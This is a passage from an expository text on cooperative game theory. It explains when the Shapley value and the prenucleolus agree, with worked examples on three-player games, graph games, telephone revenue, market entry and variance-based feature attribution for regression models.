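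Convex games show how much computation this can save. A polynomial-time method for their nucleolus has existed since 2001, but it relies on the ellipsoid method, a linear programming technique that is slow and numerically delicate in practice. Maggiorano and colleagues proposed an alternative that repeatedly splits the players into two groups. It first solves a linear program to minimize the largest excess. The dual solution identifies an "essential" coalition, which has this minimum excess at every payoff vector that achieves the minimum. This determines the totals that the nucleolus gives to the essential coalition and to everyone else. For convex games, these totals are enough to define a smaller game for each group, and the procedure continues until it reaches single players. Their paper also corrects an unpublished manuscript that claimed a similar method based on a false theorem.

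Meinhardt (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, used Maggiorano and colleagues' own four-player example to argue that the new method also fails. In that example, {1,2}, {2,3} and {2,3,4} are worth 3, {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} are worth 6, the grand coalition is worth 10 and all other coalitions are worth 0. The nucleolus is (2½, 3½, 2, 2), but every point between (3, 3, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 2, 2) has the same largest excess, −2. Meinhardt showed that if the procedure chose (2, 4, 2, 2) and reduced the game to players 2, 3 and 4, it would give them (4, 2, 2) instead of the (3½, 2, 2) they should receive.

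This objection fails because the algorithm uses only the total paid to an essential coalition, which is the same at every point on the line. Player 1's payment varies from 2 to 3 along the line, so neither {1} nor {2,3,4} is essential, and the algorithm cannot separate player 1 from the others at this step. The essential coalitions include {3} and {4}. Removing player 3 with a payment of 2 leaves a game in which {4} is again essential, also with a payment of 2. Players 1 and 2 then share 6 in a two-player game where their stand-alone worths are 0 and 1. They receive 2½ and 3½, which gives the correct nucleolus, (2½, 3½, 2, 2).

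Meinhardt's complaint about practical value is stronger. With the best subroutine that Maggiorano and colleagues cite, their bound is roughly n¹⁸ evaluations of v. Ignoring constants, this exceeds the number of coalitions, 2ⁿ, until n reaches about 125. Worst-case bounds often overstate running times, but a convex game on which the rules agree requires neither algorithm.

Agreement between the rules saves work only if we know about it in advance. Checking a single large game with Kohlberg's full criterion could take as long as computing its prenucleolus. With a theorem about a class of games, we can recognise from a game's structure that it belongs to the class and go straight to the formula.

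### The same payments from different principles

The Shapley value and the prenucleolus can agree on a game even though they rest on different principles. Kar and colleagues note that the two rules differ in their consistency properties. Hart and Mas-Colell's characterisation of the Shapley value and A. I. Sobolev's 1975 characterisation of the prenucleolus both rely on consistency, but they use different reduced games. These games differ in what a coalition of remaining players can earn with the help of players who have left.

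Sobolev's version uses a reduced game introduced by Davis and Maschler in 1965. In this game, a remaining coalition may choose which departed players to work with, but must give those players what they received in the original game. In Hart and Mas-Colell's version, the coalition must work with all the departed players and give them what the rule would assign them in a game with only the coalition and the departed players.

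In Kar and colleagues' three-player example, if player 3 leaves with a payment of 1, players 1 and 2 have 3 left to share.

| Reduced game | Player 1 alone | Player 2 alone | Together | Resulting payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Maschler | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1½ each |
| Hart and Mas-Colell | ½ | ½ | 3 | 1½ each |

Under Davis and Maschler's definition, player 1 can earn 1 alone, or join player 3 and keep 1 − 1 = 0, so player 1's worth is 1. Player 2 can earn 0 alone, or join player 3 and keep 2 − 1 = 1, so player 2's worth is also 1. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's definition, player 3 would receive ½ in a game with player 1 only and 1½ in a game with player 2 only. This leaves player 1 with 1 − ½ = ½ and player 2 with 2 − 1½ = ½. The two definitions lead to the same final payments but give players 1 and 2 different separate worths.

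The rules can disagree again if the game changes. If the three players together earned 5 instead of 4, and no other worth changed, the Shapley value would give each of them another ⅓. The prenucleolus would give players 1 and 3 another ½ each and player 2 nothing more.

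## Two- and three-player games: the complete answer

In Kar and colleagues' example, raising the worth of the whole group from 4 to 5 made the two rules give different divisions. With two players, no such change can make them differ. With three players, a short calculation shows exactly when they agree.

### Two players, and players who are all alike

In a two-player game, only the two single players can have a complaint. Their excesses are v(1) − x₁ and v(2) − x₂, and these always add up to v(1) + v(2) − v(N), because the payments add up to v(N). The larger excess is smallest when the two are equal, so the prenucleolus pays player 1

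x₁ = v(1) + ½[v(N) − v(1) − v(2)],

and player 2 likewise. The Shapley value averages what player 1 adds by arriving first, v(1), and by arriving second, v(N) − v(2), which gives the same number. If cities 1 and 2 built a network without city 3, they would save 90 and take 45 each.

In a two-player game, covariance lets us subtract each player's stand-alone worth, after which both players are worth 0 alone and are interchangeable. Any covariant and efficient rule that treats interchangeable players alike must then split the surplus equally, so such rules can disagree only when there are at least three players.

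The Shapley value and the prenucleolus also agree in a symmetric game of any size, where a coalition's worth depends only on how many members it has. The Shapley value is symmetric and efficient, so it gives each player v(N)/n. If the prenucleolus gave two players different amounts, swapping their payoffs would produce a second vector with the same ordered list of excesses, which would also be a prenucleolus. But each game has only one, so the prenucleolus must also divide v(N) equally. Both solutions are covariant, so they still agree after we add an additive game, which can give the players different stand-alone worths.

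### Three numbers for a three-player game

Suppose three players gain something by cooperating. We subtract their stand-alone worths and divide by the surplus, so that single players are worth 0 and the whole group is worth 1. Only the pairs' worths can still vary. We number the players so that {1,2} is worth a, {1,3} is worth b and {2,3} is worth c, with a ≤ b ≤ c. Player 1 is then the weakest, because the pair worth the most excludes player 1, and player 3 is the strongest. The game is superadditive if a, b and c all lie between 0 and 1.

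The Shapley payments are

- Sh₁ = (a + b)/6 + (1 − c)/3
- Sh₂ = (a + c)/6 + (1 − b)/3
- Sh₃ = (b + c)/6 + (1 − a)/3.

The nucleolus, which is the same as the prenucleolus in superadditive games, used to take more work to compute. Leng and Parlar (2009), in *Analytic Solution for the Nucleolus of a Three-Player Cooperative Game*, list earlier linear programs for finding it. Kohlberg's 1972 method uses a single program, but it needs 8! = 40,320 constraints even for three players. Owen's 1974 version needs 65.

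Legros found an explicit formula for three players in 1981. Dehez and Pacini (2025), in *Comparing the nucleolus and the Shapley value of 3-player transferable utility games*, simplified it to five cases:

| Case | Condition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | c ≤ 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 ≤ c ≤ 1 − 2b | (1 − c)/2 | (1 + c)/4 | (1 + c)/4 |
| C | 1 − 2b ≤ c ≤ 1 − 2a | (1 − c)/2 | (1 − b)/2 | (b + c)/2 |
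| D | c ≥ 1 − 2a and c ≥ 2(a + b) − 1 | (1 − c)/2 | (1 + c)/4 − (b − a)/2 | (1 + c)/4 + (b − a)/2 |
| E | c ≤ 2(a + b) − 1 | (1 + a + b − 2c)/3 | (1 + a + c − 2b)/3 | (1 + b + c − 2a)/3 |

We can derive the table by adding up excesses. At payments x, a single player i has excess −xᵢ, and the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} have excesses a − 1 + x₃, b − 1 + x₂ and c − 1 + x₁. Some sums of these excesses are the same however the players divide the 1, and each such sum limits how far the largest excess can fall:

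- The three single players' excesses sum to −1, so the largest excess is at least −1/3.
- The excesses of player 1 and {2,3} sum to c − 1, so the largest is at least −(1 − c)/2.
- The three pairs' excesses sum to a + b + c − 2, so the largest is at least (a + b + c − 2)/3.

Matching player 2 with {1,3}, or player 3 with {1,2}, gives a weaker bound because a and b are no larger than c. These are all the minimal balanced collections for three players, so by linear programming duality the smallest possible value of the largest excess equals the highest of the bounds.

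In case A the bound from the single players is the highest. All three must have excess −1/3, so they divide the worth equally. In case E the bound from the pairs is the highest, and setting the three pairs' excesses equal fixes every payment. In the other cases {1} and {2,3} have equal excesses, so player 1 receives (1 − c)/2 and players 2 and 3 share (1 + c)/2. Moving money from player 3 to player 2 raises the excesses of {3} and {1,3} and lowers those of {2} and {1,2}. The best division makes the larger of the two rising excesses equal to the larger of the two falling ones. These are the excesses of {3} and {2} in case B, {1,3} and {2} in case C, and {1,3} and {1,2} in case D.

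This derivation does not require a, b and c to lie between 0 and 1, so the table also gives the prenucleolus of games that are not superadditive.

Leng and Parlar reached equivalent formulas in two theorems, one for games with an empty core and one for all other games. The formula in case E appears in both. Dehez and Pacini mistakenly say that the core is empty throughout case E. The cities' game is a counterexample. It belongs to case E because 120 is less than 2(90 + 100) − 220 = 160, and its core is the five-sided region described earlier.

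### When the two rules agree

**Theorem.** The Shapley value and the prenucleolus of the normalised game agree if and only if a = b = c or a + b + c = 1.

*Proof.* If a = b = c, the game is symmetric and both rules divide equally. If a + b + c = 1, then c = 1 − a − b, which lies between 1 − 2b and 1 − 2a, so the game belongs to case C. There the Shapley value exceeds the prenucleolus by (a + b + c − 1)/6 for each of players 1 and 2. This difference is zero, so the rules agree for both players, and therefore also for player 3, who receives what is left under either rule.

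Conversely, suppose the rules agree. In cases B, C and D, player 1's two payments again differ by (a + b + c − 1)/6, so a + b + c = 1. In case A, the prenucleolus divides equally. The Shapley value pays player 2 (c − b)/2 more than player 1, and player 3 (b − a)/2 more than player 2, so it divides equally only if a = b = c. In case E, the corresponding gaps under the prenucleolus are c − b and b − a, twice as large as under the Shapley value. They can match only if they are zero, so again a = b = c. ∎

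The cities' game illustrates the doubling in case E. Equal division would give each city 73⅓. The Shapley value differs from this by −8⅓, 1⅔ and 6⅔, and the prenucleolus by −16⅔, 3⅓ and 13⅓.

### Why the dividend of the whole group matters

The dividend of the whole group is 1 − a − b − c, so the condition a + b + c = 1 means that this dividend is zero. Only the pairs' dividends are left to split, so the Shapley value is

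((a + b)/2, (a + c)/2, (b + c)/2).

Player 1's excess is −(a + b)/2. Players 2 and 3 receive c + (a + b)/2 between them, so the excess of {2,3} is also −(a + b)/2. The same calculation works for the other two players, so every coalition has the same excess as its complement. The Shapley value is therefore the prenucleolus, by the lemma on complements.

If the whole group has some other dividend d, each pair's excess at the Shapley value is d/3 lower than the excess of the player it leaves out. Each player's excess is therefore larger than that of the other two players as a pair when d is positive, and smaller when d is negative.

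Take a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, and let c vary:

| c | Dividend of the whole group | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | (0.283, 0.333, 0.383) | (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) |
| 0.5 | 0 | (0.25, 0.35, 0.40) | (0.25, 0.35, 0.40) |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | (0.217, 0.367, 0.417) | (0.20, 0.35, 0.45) |

When c rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the dividend of {2,3} goes up by 0.1 and the dividend of the whole group goes down by 0.1. Under the Shapley value, players 2 and 3 each gain half of the first change and lose a third of the second, for a net gain of about 0.017. Player 1 loses about 0.033.

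The nucleolus keeps player 1's excess equal to that of {2,3}, so player 1 gives up half of the 0.1. It also keeps player 2's excess equal to that of {1,3}. The worths of {2} and {1,3} have not changed, so player 2's payoff stays the same, and player 3 receives the whole 0.05 that player 1 gives up.

### An example with different stand-alone worths

A game in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) shows how to use the test without dividing by the surplus. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 25, 15 and 20 alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 40, 69 and 66, and the whole group is worth z. Subtracting the stand-alone worths leaves 0, 24 and 31 for the pairs and z − 60 for the group. The rules agree when 0 + 24 + 31 = z − 60, or z = 115.

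| z | Shapley value | Prenucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | (31, 24½, 41½) | (28, 21½, 47½) |
| 115 | (37, 30½, 47½) | (37, 30½, 47½) |
| 133 | (43, 36½, 53½) | (46, 39½, 47½) |

The Shapley value gives each player a third of any increase in z. For z from 91 to 139, the prenucleolus splits the increase equally between players 1 and 2, and player 3's payoff stays at 47½. The two rules therefore agree at only one value of z.

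At z = 97 the Shapley value is on the boundary of the core, and for smaller z it is outside the core. The prenucleolus stays in the core until the core becomes empty below z = 91.

Leng and Parlar suggest that a three-player nucleolus can cut someone's payment when the whole group earns more, as in Megiddo's example. But their inequalities contradict the conditions of the cases to which they apply them. If we write the table with the surplus in place of 1, no payment in it falls as the surplus grows. With three players, the worst that can happen is that someone's payment stays the same, as player 3's does.

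### Who gains from each rule

Which rule the weakest and strongest players prefer also depends on the sign of the whole group's dividend. Dehez and Pacini compared the payments case by case and found that when a + b + c is less than 1, player 1 does better under the nucleolus and player 3 does better under the Shapley value. When a + b + c is more than 1, the reverse holds, unless the game is symmetric.

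The excesses explain the pattern. When the pairs' worths sum to less than 1, player 1 alone has the largest excess at the Shapley value, and the nucleolus reduces it by giving player 1 more. When they sum to more than 1, {2,3} has the largest excess, and the nucleolus reduces it by giving player 1 less. The glove game is an example of the second case, where the pairs' worths sum to 2 and the nucleolus gives the owners of the right-hand gloves nothing.

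Player 2's position is less regular:

- In case A, player 2 does better under the Shapley value if b is below the midpoint of a and c, and worse if it is above.
- In case E, the preference is the other way round.
- In case C, player 2 always has the same preference as player 1.
- In cases B and D, player 2 prefers the Shapley value in about half and about two-thirds of games respectively, according to Dehez and Pacini's simulations. Integrating the formulas gives exactly these fractions.

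If every admissible combination of a, b and c is equally likely, the weakest player does better under the Shapley value in 5/6 of superadditive games (about 83 per cent), because the condition a + b + c < 1 cuts off one sixth of the unit cube.

This figure depends heavily on the class of games. Among convex games, two-thirds have a + b + c below 1, so the weakest player usually does better under the nucleolus. With three players, the pairs' worths always sum to more than 1 in games about sharing the cost of a runway, and to less than 1 in games about bidders who collude at an auction.

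### How rare agreement is

In the cube of possible values of a, b and c, the games with a + b + c = 1 form a flat slice and those with a = b = c form a line. Neither has any volume, so three worths drawn at random would almost never give a game on which the rules agree. Dehez and Pacini call the agreement "a fragile property".

A weaker kind of compatibility, in which the Shapley value is in the core, is much more common. This happens exactly when c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/4, which means that the richest pair receives at least what it could obtain on its own. Dehez and Pacini calculated that this holds for 64 per cent of three-player superadditive games with a non-empty core.

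Agreement remains rare with more players. By Kohlberg's criterion, the rules can agree only if at least two coalitions tie for the highest worth after we subtract their members' Shapley payments, because a single coalition smaller than N is never balanced. With three or more players, no two coalitions tie in every game, so each possible tie requires the worths to satisfy a linear equation that only some games satisfy. The games where the rules agree therefore lie in finitely many flat slices, which again have no volume. In two-player games, the two single players always tie, so the rules always agree.

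### The earlier result

Yokote and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that, for three-player games in which single players are worth 0, the rules agree if and only if the game is symmetric or is a PS game. In a PS game, every coalition has the same excess as its complement at the Shapley value. With three players, a pair's excess differs from the remaining player's by d/3, where d is the dividend of the whole group, so the game is a PS game exactly when d is zero. The two classifications therefore give the same answer.

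The earlier theorem covers more games, because it doesn't require superadditivity. Dehez and Pacini's version excludes Kar and colleagues' three-player example, since players 1 and 3 are worth 1 each alone but only 1 together. Subtracting the stand-alone worths leaves 2, −1 and 1 for the pairs and 2 for the whole group, so its dividend is zero and the rules agree. The later paper adds the explicit payments, a short proof and the comparison of who gains.

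Agreement may be common in applications even though it has measure zero, because the worths in an application come from some common source and are not drawn at random. For example, suppose three firms gain only from bilateral contracts, and each contract is worth the same whether or not the third firm takes part. The whole group then earns the sum of what the pairs earn, so the condition a + b + c = 1 holds whatever the contracts are worth.

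## Games built from pairs: graphs, telephone networks and regression models

The Shapley value and the prenucleolus agree for any number of players if every coalition's worth is the sum of what its members earn alone and what each pair of them adds. The game with three firms and bilateral contracts is one example.

### Weights on players and links

A game of this kind is 2-additive, meaning every coalition of three or more players has a dividend of zero. If single players are also worth 0, it is a 2-game. Subtracting the stand-alone worths turns any 2-additive game into a 2-game, and both rules are covariant, so we can study either class.

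We can draw a 2-additive game as a graph, with a point for each player and a link between each pair whose dividend is not zero. Player i's weight, wᵢ, is its stand-alone worth, and the weight of the link between i and j, wᵢⱼ, is the pair's dividend. A coalition's worth is the total weight of its members and the links between them. With 20 players, the graph has at most 210 weights, while specifying a general game takes more than a million numbers.

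Suppose four firms have stand-alone profits of 3, 0, 5 and 2, shown in brackets below. Most pairs gain by working together, but firms 2 and 4 sell competing products and earn 2 less together than apart.

```
Firm 1 (3) ------ 6 ------ Firm 2 (0)
    |                    /     |
    |                 /        |
    4              8          −2
    |           /              |
    |        /                 |
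Firm 3 (5) ----- 10 ------ Firm 4 (2)
```

Firms 1, 2 and 3 together earn 3 + 0 + 5 = 8 from their own weights and 6 + 4 + 8 = 18 from the links between them, for a total of 26. All four firms together earn 36.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the coalition's members, so each player receives its own weight plus half the weight of each adjoining link:

Sh_i(v) = wᵢ + ½ Σ wᵢⱼ, over all other players j.

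For the four firms, this gives:

| Firm | Own weight | Adjoining links | Half their total | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6, 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 6, 8, −2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4, 8, 10 | 11 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | −2, 10 | 4 | 6 |

### Why the prenucleolus pays the same

To find a coalition's excess, we add up what its members receive. Their own weights count once. Each link inside the coalition also counts once, because both of its players are members and each gets half. Each link from a member to an outsider counts half. The members therefore receive the coalition's worth plus half the weight of the links that leave it. If c(S) is the total weight of those links, known as the cut between S and the other players, then

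excess of S at the Shapley value = −½ c(S).

The same links leave S and its complement, so the two coalitions have equal excesses. The Shapley value is therefore the prenucleolus, by the lemma on complements. The argument holds whatever the signs of the weights.

The four firms can split into two groups in seven ways:

| Split | Weight of the cut | Excess of each side |
|---|---|---|
| {4} and {1,2,3} | 8 | −4 |
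| {1} and {2,3,4} | 10 | −5 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 10 | −5 |
| {2} and {1,3,4} | 12 | −6 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | 18 | −9 |
| {3} and {1,2,4} | 22 | −11 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 24 | −12 |

For example, firms 1 and 2 can earn 9 as a pair and receive 14, while firms 3 and 4 can earn 17 and receive 22, so each pair receives 5 more than it could earn on its own.

With stronger rivalry the payments can become unstable, but the two rules still agree. If the link between firms 2 and 4 has weight −12 instead of −2, the four firms earn only 26, and the Shapley value is (8, 1, 16, 1). Firm 4's links to the others now add up to −2, so firm 4 alone has an excess of 1, and so do the other three firms as a group. Every division leaves a largest excess of at least 1, because firm 4 could earn 2 alone and the other three could earn 26 together, for a total of 28, but the four firms have only 26 to share.

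The nucleolus differs from the prenucleolus here because it must give firm 4 at least its stand-alone worth of 2. It is (8, 1, 15, 2), with the extra unit coming from firm 3. Negative links never make the Shapley value differ from the prenucleolus, but they can make it differ from the nucleolus. If no link is negative, each player receives at least its own weight, and all three solutions are the same.

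### Highway income and negative cuts

The result for graphs goes back to *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994). Deng and Papadimitriou approached the subject from computer science and wanted to judge ideas of fairness by how much computation they take to apply, arguing that a fair division is of little use if finding it requires a supercomputer. General games did not suit this purpose, because just listing the worth of every coalition takes time exponential in the number of players. They therefore chose 2-games, which they described as the problem of dividing the income from a highway network among the cities it connects.

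In this setting, computing the Shapley value takes about n² additions. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that it equals the nucleolus by comparing the ordered lists of excesses two entries at a time. They credit the journal's editor and referees with suggesting the theorem in the strong form they published. Their definition of the nucleolus allows any efficient payoff vector, so their theorem is about what we call the prenucleolus and also holds for negative links.

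They also found that the core is non-empty exactly when no cut is negative. At any efficient payoff vector, the excesses of S and its complement add up to v(S) + v(N − S) − v(N), which is −c(S). If some cut is negative, at least one side of it always has a positive excess, so the core is empty. If no cut is negative, the Shapley value has no positive excess and is in the core. So whenever a graph game has a non-empty core, the core contains the Shapley value. This is not true of all cooperative games. The glove game, for example, has a non-empty core that excludes the Shapley value.

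Checking the condition is much harder than computing the payments. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether a graph has a negative cut is NP-complete, so there is no known fast method. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a heavy cut in a graph with non-negative weights. Reversing the signs of the weights turns a heavy cut into a very negative one. When a large graph game has links of both signs, we can therefore compute its prenucleolus quickly but may be unable to tell whether any coalition would do better by leaving. When all links are non-negative, the condition always holds because the game is convex. In that case, we can also quickly check whether any other proposed division is in the core by computing the maximum flow through a network.

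*On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) considers marginal contribution networks, a richer way to describe games in which each rule adds an amount to a coalition's worth when certain players are present and others are absent. Core questions are at least as hard for these networks as for graph games. The easy way to find the prenucleolus in graph games also does not work for every such network, because a rule can involve three players at once.

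Deng and Papadimitriou give an example with four players. The triple {1,2,3} is worth 3, each of the other three triples is worth 1, the whole group is worth the sum of the four triples, 6, and smaller coalitions are worth nothing. Splitting each triple's worth equally among its members gives players 1, 2 and 3 a Shapley value of 1⅔ each and player 4 a Shapley value of 1. Player 4 then has an excess of −1, while the other three together have an excess of −2. The prenucleolus makes these excesses equal by giving each player 1½.

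The difference arises because the formula gives each player half of a link's worth. When a split separates those two players, each side receives half of a worth that neither can earn alone, so the link changes both sides' excesses equally. When a split divides a group of three, the side with two players receives two-thirds of the group's worth and the other side receives one-third. The two sides' excesses then match only if the effects of several triples or larger groups cancel.

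### A core with the Shapley value at its centre

Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) show in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* that the core of a 2-additive game is symmetric around the Shapley value. Reflecting any core division through the Shapley value, so that a player who received 3 more than its Shapley value now receives 3 less, gives another division in the core. This is because the reflection gives each coalition the excess that its complement had before, so if no excess was positive before, none is positive afterwards.

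Each player's Shapley value is therefore the midpoint of the range of payoffs the player can receive in the core. In the game with a link of −2, firm 4 can receive anything from 2 to 10, and its Shapley value is 6. If every link is non-negative, the range runs from the player's own weight to that weight plus all the adjoining links. This range can be wide, so the core can contain many divisions even when the two rules agree.

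The reflection gives another proof that the prenucleolus equals the Shapley value. Reflecting an allocation swaps the excesses of each coalition and its complement, so the ordered list of excesses stays the same. The reflection of the prenucleolus is therefore also a prenucleolus. Since there is only one prenucleolus, it must be its own reflection, and the Shapley value is the only point that is its own reflection. The proof holds even when the core is empty.

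In *On the Coincidence of the Shapley Value and the Nucleolus*, Chun and Hokari (2007) had already drawn the core of a three-player game from this class, which they met while studying queues. They called the core's symmetry the central reason the two values agree. Symmetry explains the agreement only if the core's centre is the Shapley value and reflection through it exchanges excesses. The core of the glove game is a single point, so it is symmetric, but that point is not the Shapley value.

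2-additive games also make good tests for software because their prenucleolus is known in advance. Delbianco and Tohmé describe a common mistake in programs that compute the prenucleolus by repeated linear programming. After each round, the program fixes the excess of every coalition that has the largest excess at the solution it found, even if that excess could still fall. In a four-player game whose worth comes only from links of weight 1 between players 1 and 2 and between players 2 and 3, such a program can return (1, 0, 1, 0). The correct answer is (½, 1, ½, 0), which gives each player half the weight of each of their links.

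### Telephone revenue and paid information

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Problems in Telecommunication* (van den Nouweland, Borm and colleagues, 1996; working paper 1994) studies two problems about sharing telephone revenue that lead to the same class of games. One is the rerouting of international calls, and the other is the Terrestrial Flight Telephone System, which let airline passengers call people on the ground. *Application of a New Terrestrial Telecommunications System in the European Air Traffic* (Marin and Kovac-Striko, 1998) describes this system as a pan-European cellular network, so operating it required cooperation across borders.

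The in-flight games are sums of non-negative multiples of unanimity games on pairs, so each part of the revenue depends on exactly two parties. If a call needs an airline from one country and a ground station in another, its revenue is assigned to the link between those two countries. A coalition's worth is the revenue from calls for which it contains both countries. Each country then receives half the revenue on each of its links, which can be calculated without game theory. Because no link has negative revenue, this division is also in the core.

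Brânzei, Tijs and Timmer (2000), in *Cones of Games arising from Market Entry Problems*, found the same structure in a problem about information. An entrepreneur can enter several markets, each of which may turn out good or bad. Entering without further information is not worthwhile on average. Informants know the true state of certain markets, and with their help the entrepreneur can enter only the good ones. A coalition that includes the entrepreneur earns the expected reward from every market that at least one of its informants knows about, and any other coalition earns nothing.

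One of their markets yields 20 with probability ½ and otherwise loses 40, so an entrepreneur who enters without information loses 10 on average. With an informant who knows whether the market is good, the entrepreneur enters only when it is, which makes the market worth ½ × 20 = 10. If only one informant knows this, the market is a link of weight 10 between that informant and the entrepreneur, and they receive 5 each. When every market has exactly one informant, the graph is a star with the entrepreneur at its centre. Brânzei and colleagues note that the Shapley value then coincides with the nucleolus and with the τ-value, a compromise between an upper and a lower bound on each player's payment.

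In their own example, informants 1 and 2 know about a market worth 10, and informants 2 and 3 know about another worth 50. Each market is now a scaled copy of the glove game, with the entrepreneur owning the scarce glove.

| | Entrepreneur | Informant 1 | Informant 2 | Informant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 40 | 1⅔ | 10 | 8⅓ |
| Nucleolus | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nucleolus gives each informant half of what the group would lose without that informant. Here that loss is zero, because someone else always knows the same thing. An informant's Shapley value is still positive, because it counts the orders in which that informant arrives before the other one with the same information.

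In a market-entry game, if k informants know about a market, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/(k(k + 1)) of its worth, since an informant adds something only when, among the entrepreneur and the k informants, the entrepreneur comes first and that informant second. The nucleolus gives them nothing from the market when k is two or more. The two rules therefore agree exactly when no market of positive worth has more than one informant. Brânzei and colleagues showed that the games with one informant per market are also exactly the convex ones, so a market-entry game is convex exactly when the two rules agree. This is not true of cooperative games in general.

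Links can also measure similarity. Dhamal, Bhat and colleagues (2012), in *Pattern Clustering using Cooperative Game Theory*, treat the points in a data set as players and define a group's worth as the total similarity of its pairs. A point's Shapley value is half its total similarity to the others, so it is high where points are dense, and their algorithm uses the highest-valued points as cluster centres. They show that four solution concepts agree in this game and take that as support for their definition of worth. The agreement supports using the Shapley formula as a shortcut, but it is little evidence for their measure of similarity, because any other non-negative measure would produce the same agreement.

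### The variance of a linear model's predictions

Delbianco and Tohmé established the symmetry of the core in a paper on explaining statistical models. Feature attribution divides the credit for a model's predictions among its input variables, or features, and the Shapley value is the standard way to do this. They asked whether a group of features could account for more than the credit it receives.

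In their game, the players are the features. The worth of a group of features is the variance of the model's predictions when those features take their observed values and all the others stay at a fixed baseline. Suppose the model is linear, so that each prediction is a constant plus a sum of contributions βᵢxᵢ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair, so the game is 2-additive, with weights

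wᵢ = βᵢ² Var(xᵢ) and wᵢⱼ = 2βᵢβⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Two features are linked only if they are correlated. The Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ times the covariance of xᵢ with the prediction, a formula that statisticians already used to divide up variance. The theorem on 2-additive games shows that this value is also the prenucleolus, for any linear model and any pattern of correlation.

The cut between two groups of features is twice the covariance between their contributions. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when we cannot split the features into two groups whose contributions are negatively correlated. Suppose two features' contributions have variances 4 and 1 and covariance −1. The prediction has variance 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, and the Shapley value is (3, 0). The features are worth 4 and 1 on their own, so the Shapley value gives each feature 1 less than it is worth alone. No division of 3 can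 give both features at least what they are worth alone, so the core is empty.

Delbianco and Tohmé applied the method to the prices of 807 mobile phones. They used a regression that drops features of little use, and it kept five of seven. All the links were non-negative, so the core was non-empty. The table gives shares of the variance of the predicted log price:

| Feature | Own weight | Shapley value and nucleolus | Range in the core | Average SHAP share |
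|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | 0.300 | 0.466 | 0.300 to 0.633 | 0.425 |
| Storage | 0.160 | 0.300 | 0.160 to 0.439 | 0.259 |
| Battery | 0.059 | 0.163 | 0.059 to 0.267 | 0.172 |
| Main camera | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.045 to 0.089 | 0.126 |
| Front camera | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 to 0.007 | 0.019 |

The last column comes from SHAP, a popular method that computes Shapley values for each prediction separately. Analysts usually average their absolute values over all predictions, which does not give the Shapley value of the variance game. The averages give rating, storage and battery 0.856 of the total, though these three features generate about 0.905 by themselves. Delbianco and Tohmé conclude that the usual explanation is unstable. That conclusion depends on accepting variance as the amount to be divided, whereas average SHAP shares measure the typical size of a feature's effect.

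Whether the core was non-empty also depended on the sample. When Delbianco and Tohmé re-estimated the model on 50 random resamples of the data, the core was non-empty in only 42 per cent of them. In the others, the regression sometimes included one of the dropped features with a tiny coefficient of the wrong sign, which created slightly negative links. The resulting shortfalls were small, at most 0.014 of the variance. The two rules still agreed in every resample, since their agreement does not depend on signs.

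### A forecaster with larger interactions

The variance game of a nonlinear model can have dividends of any order. Delbianco and Tohmé's second model predicts the quantity in a retail order from 15 features, such as unit price, unit cost and store. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. With 15 features there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 coalitions, few enough to compute the worth of each one exactly.

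The dividends of triples were larger in total absolute value than those of pairs, and those of groups of four and five also mattered. The core was empty, and every division left some coalition short by at least 61 per cent of the total variance. The nucleolus differed most from the Shapley value for profit margin, which received −0.197 of the variance under the nucleolus and −0.011 under the Shapley value. Margin, price and cost carry overlapping information, and margin offsets the other two much more strongly under the nucleolus.

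Delbianco and Tohmé stress that the model did slightly worse on new orders than predicting the average every time. We therefore can't learn anything about retail orders from the gap between the rules. But the gap is a real property of the fitted model, and it shows how much the rules can differ once interactions go beyond pairs.

It also exposes a trap in a common shortcut. When a game has too many coalitions to evaluate, analysts often estimate a simpler one from a sample, keeping only the dividends of single players and pairs. The simpler game is 2-additive, so its nucleolus can only reproduce its own Shapley value. Delbianco and Tohmé fitted such approximations to 2,000 coalitions, along with others that included triples, and compared them with the exact game:

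| Largest groups included | Dividends kept | Fit to the other coalitions (R²) | Largest error in the nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 23 | 0.865 | 0.169 |
| Pairs | 51 | 0.893 | 0.178 |
| Pairs | 119 | 0.898 | 0.184 |
| Triples | 68 | 0.973 | 0.128 |
| Triples | 142 | 0.991 | 0.074 |
| Triples | 239 | 0.996 | 0.038 |
| Triples | 498 | 0.997 | 0.018 |

Adding more pairs improved the fit but made the estimate of the nucleolus slightly less accurate. Its error stayed close to 0.185, the gap between the Shapley value and the nucleolus in the exact game, as expected from an approximation that can track only the Shapley value. Including triples brought the error below 0.02, but only with 498 dividends. With 68 dividends, the fit looked excellent but the error was still 0.128.

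Delbianco and Tohmé also required all the interactions in the approximation to be non-negative, which guarantees a convex game and a non-empty core. The fitted interactions were then all zero, leaving an additive game with only one division in its core. That division is stable in the approximation, but in the exact game it leaves one coalition short of its worth by about 72 per cent of the variance.

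## Games in which complementary contributions have a constant sum

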